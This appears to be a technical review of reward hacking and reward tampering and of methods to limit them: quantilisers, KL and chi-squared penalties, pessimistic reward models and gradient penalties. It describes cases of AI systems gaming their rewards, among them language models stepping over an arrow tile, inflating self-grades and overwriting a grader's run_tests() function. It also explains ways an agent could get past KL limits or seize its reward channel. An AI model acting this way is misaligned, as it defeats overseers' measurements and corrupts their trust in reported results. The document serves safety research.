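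This agent is also impractical because it must first estimate the results of every policy. A world with 25 states and five actions has about 300 quadrillion policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state. The algorithm in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids listing them all and finds a policy that does not depend on past states, but the algorithm requires a base policy and additive costs.

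### Why softmax and epsilon-greedy choice fail

Many reinforcement learning programs already make some random choices. An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally takes one at random. A softmax agent can take any action, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value.

Everitt and colleagues show with a two-state example that this kind of randomness does not give the same protection. Suppose an agent has 100 buttons. One leads to an honest state, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.99. The other 99 lead to a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. Both kinds of agent assign slightly higher values to the 99 buttons. More randomness does not help them, because even an agent that pressed buttons entirely at random would reach the corrupt state 99% of the time.

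The quantiliser chooses between the two states instead of the 100 buttons, so it has an even chance of choosing the honest state. Its regret is about 0.5, while the other agents' regret is close to 0.99. If it sampled uniformly from the buttons, it would do as badly as the other agents. Random choice helps only if corruption is rare among the options the agent samples from.

A related technique, entropy regularisation, rewards an agent for being unpredictable. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested it on language models playing simple text-based grid games. In one game, a boat earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22, but their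 hidden score for the intended task was near 0. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50.

A small entropy bonus did not stop this behaviour, and one ten times as large made the models' output incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the bonus varies individual words, whereas the models needed to stick to a different course of action for longer. The quantiliser of Everitt and colleagues does this, but Çağatan and Zhao did not test a quantiliser.

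### The gridworld experiment

Everitt and colleagues compared agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. One agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, and took a random action 10% of the time. Each agent had 100 runs of one million steps.

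The table gives each agent's average true reward and, for the quantilisers, the standard deviation across runs. For the other agents, the standard deviation was about 0.005 or less.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
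| Quantiliser, threshold 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its observed reward was 0.924 and the quantilisers' were between 0.915 and 0.926, so someone who saw only the observed rewards could not have told which agent was doing the intended task.

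The quantilisers' results vary so much because each run depends on a single random choice. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile above the threshold, the agent should pick a goal tile in four out of five runs. That would give an average true reward of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.36, close to the measured results. The differences between thresholds in that column may therefore be due to chance.

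The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should select the same two tiles and give an average of about 0.45. The measured averages are lower and fall steeply as the threshold rises. Everitt and colleagues do not explain why, and the agent they ran may have differed from the one in their proof. At a threshold of 0.8, the quantiliser's lead over softmax is too small to rule out chance.

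These results also show why good states must be common. With one corrupt tile in 25, the theorem gives a threshold of 0.8 and guarantees a true reward of 0.64, but only if at least five tiles have a true reward of 0.8 or more. The grid had at most four such tiles, and with only one, the average true reward was 0.049. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues warn that losses can be much larger when many states are corrupt or few have high reward.

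### Corruption that the agent creates

The model fits best when a fault exists in a few fixed places. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's games, for example, an agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini reached an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden score of 3.4, which is consistent with using the bucket. A quantiliser might do better if there were many other ways to earn a high observed reward.

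Everitt and colleagues are cautious about whether quantilisation would prevent wireheading. In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect a quantiliser could give up about 20% of its observed reward and choose among many winning policies. Wireheading may bring a much larger gain, so a quantiliser might have to give up a lot of observed reward to avoid it. But they think wireheading policies may be comparatively rare, because overriding a sensor may take a very deliberate sequence of actions. If so, a quantiliser "may be less likely to wirehead".

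That rarity may not last as agents become more capable. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that an agent may choose among high-level actions, each of which sets off a long sequence of smaller ones. A robot that sends individual commands to its motors has to make a long and unlikely series of choices to tape over a lens, while a robot that can give itself the instruction "cover the lens" has to make only one.

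Tampering can also create many corrupt states. Suppose the office-cleaning robot's office can be in 1,000 conditions, with true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. While the lens is clear, about 100 of these conditions pass a threshold of 0.9. But each condition also has a version in which the robot has taped a picture of a clean office over its lens, and all 1,000 of those versions report a reward of 1. A quantiliser that picks at random, with equal probability, from the 1,100 states that pass the threshold would choose one with a taped lens about 91% of the time. Half of all states are now corrupt, and the limit on regret rises to 0.91.

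The count also depends on how finely the designers divide the world into states. If they describe the shower as a hundred positions under the water instead of one state, a quantiliser that gives every state an equal chance would be more likely to choose the shower. Sampling from a trusted base policy avoids this problem.

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which agents can corrupt their own reward. The agent's task is to collect apples, but its reward signal is stored as the distance between two blocks that it can pick up. In the experiments that Kumar and colleagues describe, an agent that used ordinary reinforcement learning ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them away. Moving the blocks changed the signal far more than collecting any apple did. Corrupt states are unlikely to be rare in such a world, because the blocks can stand in many wrong positions.

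Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function stays fixed. They leave open what happens if the agent can change it, for instance by building a "delusion box" that controls what it observes. Including such changes in the description of each state, as in the example of the taped lens, brings them into the model but may break its assumptions. The guarantee requires that the agent can always get from any state to any other, and that it visits every state before making its random choice, including those in which it controls its own reward. If one of those states gave the agent lasting control, as in Cohen's argument, the agent might never return from exploring to make that choice.

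## Penalties for departing from a base policy

Developers of language models rarely sample from the top of a ranking as a quantiliser does. To soften the optimisation, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to maximise

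average proxy reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where the reward model supplies the proxy reward, π is the policy in training, and π₀ is the base policy, usually the same model before this stage. In this formula β is a number that the developers choose. It sets the price of departing from the base policy, in points of reward per nat. With β at zero the model is a plain maximiser, and a very high β keeps it close to where it started.

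The reward model learned from answers much like the base policy's, so it should make few serious mistakes about answers of that kind. The penalty is meant to keep the policy in the region where the proxy is accurate. Suppose that the base policy is acceptable: it does the task tolerably well and almost never tampers. (A base policy that is a learned imitation of people may fall short of this.)

The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies the base policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy reward U(a):

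π(a) = π₀(a) × e^(U(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table applies this rule to the office-cleaning robot once it believes the camera hypothesis, with the same scores and the same human cleaners as in the quantiliser example.

| Action | Proxy score | Base policy | β = 10 | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape the lens | 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0016% | 0.016% | 3.6% | 84.6% |
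| Clean every corner | 95 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 23.3% | 96.4% | 15.4% |
| Clean carefully | 85 | 5% | 18.4% | 39.5% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Clean as usual | 70 | 94.5999% | 77.6% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% |

As β falls to 1, the robot cleans better but also tapes the lens more often, and at 0.5 it tapes the lens in most shifts. At β = 5 its average score is about 82 and it tapes the lens in 0.016% of shifts. The 1% quantiliser has a higher average score, 89, and tapes the lens less often, in 0.01% of shifts.

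A quantiliser uses only the ranking of actions, so it would behave the same if a taped lens scored 200 instead of 100. Under the KL penalty with β = 5, that change would raise the rate of taping from 0.016% to about 99.999%. The penalty sets no fixed cap on how much more likely an action can become, so its protection depends on how large the proxy's errors can get.

### When errors have heavy tails

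In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out which kinds of reward error make the penalty fail. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examine how often the base policy produces very large errors.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Formally, e^(ct) × P(X > t) goes to infinity for every c > 0. Financial returns are an example, because huge gains and losses are much more common than they would be under a bell curve, which is light-tailed.

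Suppose that, under the base policy, the chance of a proxy reward of at least t is 1/t². A reward of at least 1,000,000 then occurs once in a trillion tries. A new policy could copy the base policy almost all the time but reach such a reward once in 100,000 tries. This would raise its average reward by at least about 10, since 1,000,000/100,000 = 10. By the formula for raising the probability of a rare event, its KL divergence from the base policy would be about 0.00001 × ln(10,000,000) − 0.00001, or 0.00015 nats. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points per nat, the new policy would lose only about 0.15 points for a gain of at least about 10.

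Aiming for rarer and larger rewards is better still:

| Reward | Chance under the base policy | Chance under the new policy | Added to the average | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100 million | 10 | 0.0000002 |
| 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.00003 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if proxy reward under the base policy has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both. The result also applies to language models, where each step adds a piece of text and the reward depends only on the finished answer.

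Meanwhile the true reward hardly changes, because the new policy behaves like the base policy in 99,999 tries out of 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot rise above the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the theorem shows only that the optimisation fails to raise the true reward.

Harm is a separate matter. In the example, an event that used to happen once in a trillion tries becomes ten million times as likely. If the event is an act of tampering and the model has a million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day. A 1% quantiliser could make the event at most a hundred times as likely.

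The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. With an ordinary penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence keep growing, in which case the true reward could grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, which developers often do by adjusting β during training. In their toy model, an AI can change the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward and how extreme each hack is. To get more reward at the same divergence, it must make its hacks more extreme and either hack less often or lower the quality of its answers. Once the reward is large, lowering quality allows a much bigger gain in reward than hacking less often.

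### When errors have light tails

When rewards are light-tailed, a small divergence from the base policy allows only a small gain in average reward. If the chance of a reward above t were e^(−t) instead of 1/t², raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6 nats, about 50,000 times as much as in the first row of the table.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formula for the penalised policy contains the factor e^(U/β), which splits into e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). When V and X are independent, the policy therefore selects for true reward exactly as it would if there were no error. It also selects for error, which increases the divergence without reducing the true reward. If both parts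 follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 4 points at a divergence of 4 nats, and 2 of those points are true reward.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect it to fail in practice. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality, but can be large for middling answers and is absent for very good and very bad ones. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores never raises quality beyond the middling range, even though nothing in the example is heavy-tailed.

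To find out which case applies to real reward models, they scored 30,000 random strings of text with each of two open reward models, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger of the two. The scores for the chat model's answers roughly followed a bell curve. One model's scores for the random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. They also searched directly for text that the larger reward model overrates. The best string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

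This suggests that the reward is light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. A light-tailed reward also does not rule out errors that depend on quality. Earlier work found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this dependence is why. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training with flawed reward models has worked as well as it has.

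The same division between heavy and light tails applies to a quantiliser, which picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error. A quantiliser with a very small q would then get little more true reward than its base policy, though its bound on harm would still hold.

### Capping the reward

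A reward with an upper limit cannot have a heavy tail. If scores run from 0 to 100, an event that happens once in 100,000 tries can add at most 0.001 to the average, no matter how the agent causes it.

Capping the score also makes the KL penalty act more like a quantiliser. With scores between 0 and 100, the best penalised policy can make no action more than e^(100/β) times as likely as it is under the base policy. At β = 20 that factor is about 148, the same limit as a quantiliser with q of about 0.7%. At β = 5 the factor is about 485 million, which limits the policy very little.

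Capping can itself distort the reward. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program whose designers care about very large profits and losses. Clipping its rewards would remove any extra incentive to avoid a huge loss rather than a large one. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without ill effects.

### Does a seized reward channel resemble a heavy tail?

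The reward models in these tests scored text, and no text could change how they scored it. An agent that can affect its own reward channel may face a very different distribution of rewards.

Suppose in one shift in a million the base policy happens to type digits into the memory cell that holds the robot's reward. After each digit, it has a one in a hundred chance of typing another. Each further digit makes the number ten times as large and a hundred times as rare, which gives the 1/t² tail from the worked example. Other fixed chances of continuing give other powers of t, all heavy-tailed. So if the reward channel can carry any number, seizing it resembles the worst case in the theorem, even if the scoring program never makes a large error by itself.

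A channel with a cap does not have this problem in any single shift, but lasting control has a similar effect over a long future. Suppose honest cleaning earns 0.8 points per shift and a taped lens earns 1, and that the tape stays on once the robot has applied it. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of applying the tape, making that act certain adds 13.8 nats of divergence. The robot is penalised for this only once, provided that it then does whatever the base policy would do with a taped lens. At β = 1 point per nat, the extra reward exceeds the penalty after about 70 shifts, and a higher β only increases the number of shifts needed.

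A model that grades its own work has the simplest kind of access to its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested this with two small models on three tasks. When their own grades set their rewards, the models inflated the grades without becoming more accurate, most of all on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit such access without an elaborate plan, but it did not test KL penalties.

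### Measuring distance differently

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation works badly even when the base policy is perfectly trustworthy, although such a limit may look stricter than one on KL divergence because it caps the change in every probability directly. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward.

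If the limit lets the robot move one percentage point of probability, the robot takes it from ordinary cleaning and puts all of it on taping the lens, whose probability rises from 0.0001% to 1.0001%. Careful cleaning gains nothing, because taping scores highest and a percentage point counts the same towards the limit however rare the action was under the base policy. An action that the base policy never takes could also rise to 1%, whereas any finite KL limit would keep it at zero. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues consider KL divergence the better choice for safety.

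The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases in an action's probability even more heavily than KL does. It averages π/π₀ − 1 over the new policy's actions, while KL averages the natural logarithm of π/π₀. An action that has become a million times as likely therefore counts as about a million in the average, rather than 13.8.

| Chance under the base policy | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence in nats | Chi-squared divergence |
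|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 13.8 | 1,000,000 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a penalty based on this measure from their correlation-based definition of reward hacking. Under that definition, hacking means earning less true reward than the base policy. In a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) explains that the base policy represents the behaviour designers had in mind when they wrote the reward, or the behaviour they collected to learn it from.

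One example is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speeds and shorter commutes are correlated. But cars trained on average speed alone learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never moved.

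### A guarantee from correlation

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [ gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the base policy, and each gain is a number of standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose the proxy reward has risen by 1.5 standard deviations and χ² is 4. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives −0.46, so the agent may have done worse than the base policy.

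The bound does not depend on what the agent has inferred about its reward, so it covers tampering as well as ordinary errors. But using it requires an estimate of r, and therefore some measurements of the true reward. The bound is also in standard deviations, and if the base policy very occasionally causes a disaster, the standard deviation of the true reward may be so large that the guarantee is of little use. If the proxy's standard deviation is infinite, as it is with the 1/t² tail, the bound gives no guarantee. An agent can then get a large gain with very little chi-squared divergence by spreading the extra probability over many extreme rewards.

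The penalty usually used in language-model training compares the trained and base policies' choices of action in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty instead compares how often the two policies visit each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step differed little from it in its actions, but left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

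This difference matters for tampering, because one unusual act can change every situation that follows. A penalty on actions applies once, when the robot tapes the lens, whereas a penalty on situations applies in every shift that it spends with the lens taped. Suppose the human cleaners' lens is taped in one shift in a million, the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy's standard deviation is 0.1 points. The theory then suggests a penalty of 0.06 × √χ². For a robot whose lens is always taped, this is about 60 points per shift, against a gain of 0.2, so taping would not become worthwhile however many shifts lay ahead.

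The penalty outweighs the gain of 0.2 only because the base policy so rarely has a taped lens. The penalty also depends on detecting the tape. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a second network that learns to tell the two policies' situations apart. If that network received only the robot's camera images, it might not distinguish a photograph of a clean floor over the lens from an ordinary clean office.

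### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in the traffic and diabetes simulations, a simulated pandemic, language-model training and a small grid world. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the penalty strength that worked best in each case. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
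|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its base policy. The usual KL penalty prevented that almost everywhere, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulations the agent did only about as well as the base policy. Penalising departures in the situations the agent reaches allowed real improvement. Chi-squared outperformed KL less consistently. A KL penalty on situations did best in the pandemic simulation, with −10.24, and the two measures were close in language-model training. Outside a simulation, designers could not use the true reward to choose the best penalty strength.

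The grid world comes closest to tampering. As in the tomato game with the bucket, the robot can make every plant appear watered, here by standing in a sprinkler. With the chi-squared penalty, the robot's true reward stayed well above the base policy's and also exceeded the 8.54 earned by an agent trained on the true reward. Some of the differences therefore probably reflect how well the training algorithm worked. These agents learned by trial and error and had no description of how the reward arose.

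### Making the reward model pessimistic

A penalty on distance treats all unfamiliar behaviour as suspect, including good behaviour. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution into the reward model instead, in three steps:

1. Train a reward model on people's comparisons in the usual way.
2. Repeatedly draw 64 answers from the base policy, pick the one that the reward model rates highest, and adjust the model to lower that rating relative to an ordinary answer. The model must still predict the people's comparisons well.
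3. Train a policy to maximise the adjusted reward, with no KL penalty.

They tested this on summaries of forum posts, using a model with a billion parameters. Another language model judged how often each policy's summaries were better than a person's.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
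| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward collapsed, while the one trained on the pessimistic reward did well despite diverging enormously from the base policy. A large divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. But the best result was only 0.6 percentage points above ordinary training with a KL penalty, so on this task the pessimistic reward replaced the penalty without clearly improving on it.

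Xu and colleagues also prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any comparable policy that the data covers. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model could have learned. In the camera example, the model would have to be able to represent the cleanliness of the office, not only what the pictures show. Pessimism also protects only against errors in the model's ratings, so an agent that could overwrite the ratings after the model produced them would avoid it.

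### Penalising sharp peaks

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) also drop the base policy from the objective. They argue that reward hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change to the network's parameters makes the reward fall steeply. Two nearly identical answers should have similar true rewards, so a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one.

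The method subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient of the average proxy reward. This length measures how steeply the reward can rise as the network's parameters change. To estimate the penalty's effect, the training program computes the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once a small step away. The penalty makes training favour broad, flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the reward.

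In one test, a model learned to solve school mathematics problems, and a small language model judged its answers. The trained model could fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the share of correct answers for two model sizes.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
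| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

In the runs without a penalty, the gradient grew larger as the hacking began, as the theory predicts. The gradient penalty also beat the KL penalty when a reward model scored general instructions, by 59.2% to 52.8% in the largest model tested. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects in which a fixed rule checks the answers have dropped the KL penalty because that penalty slows learning. The gradient penalty could suit such projects, since it places no limit on how far a model moves from its starting point.

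It is much less clear whether this would work against tampering. *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF*, an earlier forum proposal, starts from the same intuition that a reward-hacking policy lies in a sharp region, where it earns far more than similar policies would. Seizing a reward channel might fit this description, because a plan that is simple to describe can still be fragile to carry out. If it takes five steps in the right order, an agent that gets only four right may earn no reward and alarm its operator.

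But some ways of seizing control may be both simple and reliable, such as putting tape over a lens. An agent that plans well can also make a fragile scheme sturdier by adding checks and fallbacks. Cohen's argument implies that it would, since an agent that wants to keep its reward has a reason to guard against every disturbance. A penalty on sharp peaks might then steer training away from clumsy tampering and towards tampering that is hard to undo. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a general form of this problem, which is that their method could cause reward hacking if the proxy has peaks that are flat but wrong. A small gradient would then falsely make training look safe. They did not see this in their experiments, but none of those experiments let a model seize its reward channel.

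### A penalty tested on a model that can overwrite its tests

Zhao, Wu and colleagues did give a model that opportunity in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, published in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a flawed grader. The grader calls a function named run_tests(), and if the model's answer contains its own function of that name, the grader uses it. An answer whose run_tests() checks nothing therefore earns the same reward as a correct solution. This is reward tampering, since the model replaces part of the process that scores it.

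In the evaluation, the untrained model never overwrote the tests while giving a wrong solution. After 200 training updates without a penalty, the model did so in 49.8% of answers under the prompt used in training. A prompt that told it not to hack did not lower the rate, which was 53.6%. These figures leave out answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so the full rate of tampering may be higher.

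| Method | Tests overwritten, solution wrong | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 38.0% |
| No penalty | 49.8% | 45.4% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 40.7% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 0.2% | 44.2% |

The ordinary KL penalty stopped the tampering mostly by keeping the model from learning. The trained model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's under all four prompts in the comparison.

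Zhao and colleagues propose a narrower penalty. They suggest that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, and that changes to this persona spread to other contexts. Their method trains the model under a prompt that casts it as an expert programmer, but applies the KL penalty only to the answers it gives without that prompt. The model can still improve at programming, but tampering almost disappeared even under the programmer prompt. Zhao and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries, and the penalty made it less likely to try overwriting the tests.

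The gain in accuracy is less certain than the fall in tampering. The number of correct answers under the two penalties differs by about five out of 150 test problems, and results without a penalty varied by more than that between runs.

If this explanation is right, the method is a form of containment, and the model avoids writing an empty test function because training never led it to try one. The grader still gives full reward for an empty test function, so a model that already knew about the flaw could exploit it without first discovering it in training. At the weakest setting of the persona-preserving penalty, the exploit rate was at most 0.7% under ordinary prompts but 7.6% under a prompt that described the loophole and told the model to use it. Stronger settings reduced the 7.6% rate.

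This is also the only one of these penalty tests in which the model was explicitly told about a grader it could tamper with. Every problem ended by naming the function that would evaluate the solution, though the training prompt did not say that the model could replace it. The other experiments did not examine what the agents understood about their rewards. None of them planted a belief about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and then varied the penalty's strength to see whether the model still acted on that belief.

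## When the base policy is a learned imitation of people

A KL penalty is only as protective as its base policy. The office-cleaning robot's base policy was the behaviour of human cleaners, but real developers cannot write people's behaviour into a formula, so they use a model that has learned to predict it, such as a language model trained on human text. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit based on such a model may fail to constrain a capable agent, even if the people it imitates would never do anything dangerous.

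Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could seize control of its own reward, as in Cohen's argument about the camera. If seizing control is the only way to keep reward near its maximum permanently, then to prevent that, a KL limit has to stop the agent from getting near-maximal reward. They ask how tight the limit must be to do so.

### Close to the model but far from the people

The first result uses a coin, with heads standing for taping the lens. In this example, the cleaners never tape it. An imitator has watched them for 200 shifts, too few to tell "never" from "once in 200", so it gives heads a probability of 0.5%. An agent then copies the imitator exactly.

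The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the cleaners' is ln(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats. But the agent's divergence from the cleaners is infinite, because it sometimes does something they never do. This can happen however close the agent and the cleaners both are to the imitator (Proposition 1 of the paper). With ordinary distances, by contrast, two towns that are each a mile from a third can be at most two miles apart.

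Training an imitator makes the cleaners' divergence from the imitator small, but doesn't guarantee that the imitator's behaviour stays close to theirs. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, that the training loss becomes very large if a model gives almost no probability to something in its data, so the model spreads its probability widely. Giving 0.5% to something people never do adds only about 0.005 nats to the loss, so training hardly corrects it. But an agent that wants heads can make that behaviour certain with a divergence from the imitator of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats.

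### Description length

More data would lower the 0.5%, at least for situations like those in the data. The paper's main theorem concerns situations absent from the data, where the imitator's predictions depend on which explanations are simple by its own measure of simplicity.

The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A million coin tosses usually have no description much shorter than the full list of results.

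Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction based on this measure. It starts with every program that could have generated the data and gives a program of n bits an initial weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can carry this out exactly, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

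### Waiting for the first fire alarm

Suppose one program describes the cleaners perfectly, and the fire alarm has never sounded while the imitator was watching them. The theorem's argument then runs as follows:

1. Take a variant of the program that behaves identically until the alarm first sounds, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the variant starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
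2. Until the alarm sounds, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of ordinary data can change the ratio of their weights.
3. Every other program that might describe the cleaners has a variant like this too. When the alarm sounds, the imitator therefore gives a probability of about one in a million to the idea that a cleaner would now maximise reward.
4. An agent that does maximise reward from this moment has a divergence of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, from the imitator. It pays most of this at the start. The imitator treats the agent's actions as evidence about how cleaners behave, so it soon expects more of the same.

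In general, for any simple event E that has not happened before, some policy gets within any chosen margin of the highest achievable score from then on, at a cost in nats below

( K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d ) × ln 2.

K stands for description length in bits, and U is the rule that scores the agent's whole history, which can be very short, such as "add up the rewards". The number v is a target just below the best achievable score, and ξ is the probability that the predictive model gave to everything that has happened so far. The program needs the product of v and ξ to check whether its search has found a good enough plan, and a slight change to v may make this product simpler to describe. The constant d covers the remaining code. The proof supports this bound, but the printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes its bound looser.

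Real code would need more than 20 bits. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but it has to cover a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. If everything together took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, so a limit of 10 or 20 nats over the agent's lifetime might still work. However, the bound does not depend on how long the agent maximises, whereas a limit of 0.04 nats per action adds up to 693 nats after about 17,000 actions.

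The agent can also save its allowance by copying the imitator until the alarm sounds, and then use all of it at once.

None of this requires a heavy-tailed reward. In the theorem, the score for a whole history is already between 0 and 1, so capping the reward does not help. The problem is that the agent exploits the imitator's uncertainty about people.

An imitator acting alone would follow the reward-maximising variant about once in a million first alarms. The danger comes from adding an optimiser that searches for that variant. Consistent with this, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would by itself threaten human extinction.

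### Why more data hardly helps

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that are new to the imitator. Once the imitator has seen people respond to a fire alarm, the agent must wait for a different new event, which may take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month.

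Proposition 2 bounds how fast this safety margin grows. As time passes, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually grows more slowly than the base-2 logarithm of the base-2 logarithm of the number of time steps, which rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 between a million steps and a trillion.

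The proof uses events of the form "it is now step T", each of which is new when it happens. Some enormous values of T have short descriptions, such as a one followed by a hundred zeros, so there is always a simple new event still to come.

But the proposition does not guarantee that the agent will meet a simple new event within its working life, so its practical importance depends on how often such events occur. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

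### The silent teacher

Whether this applies to language models depends on how closely they resemble the ideal predictor. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they approximate it. Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text.

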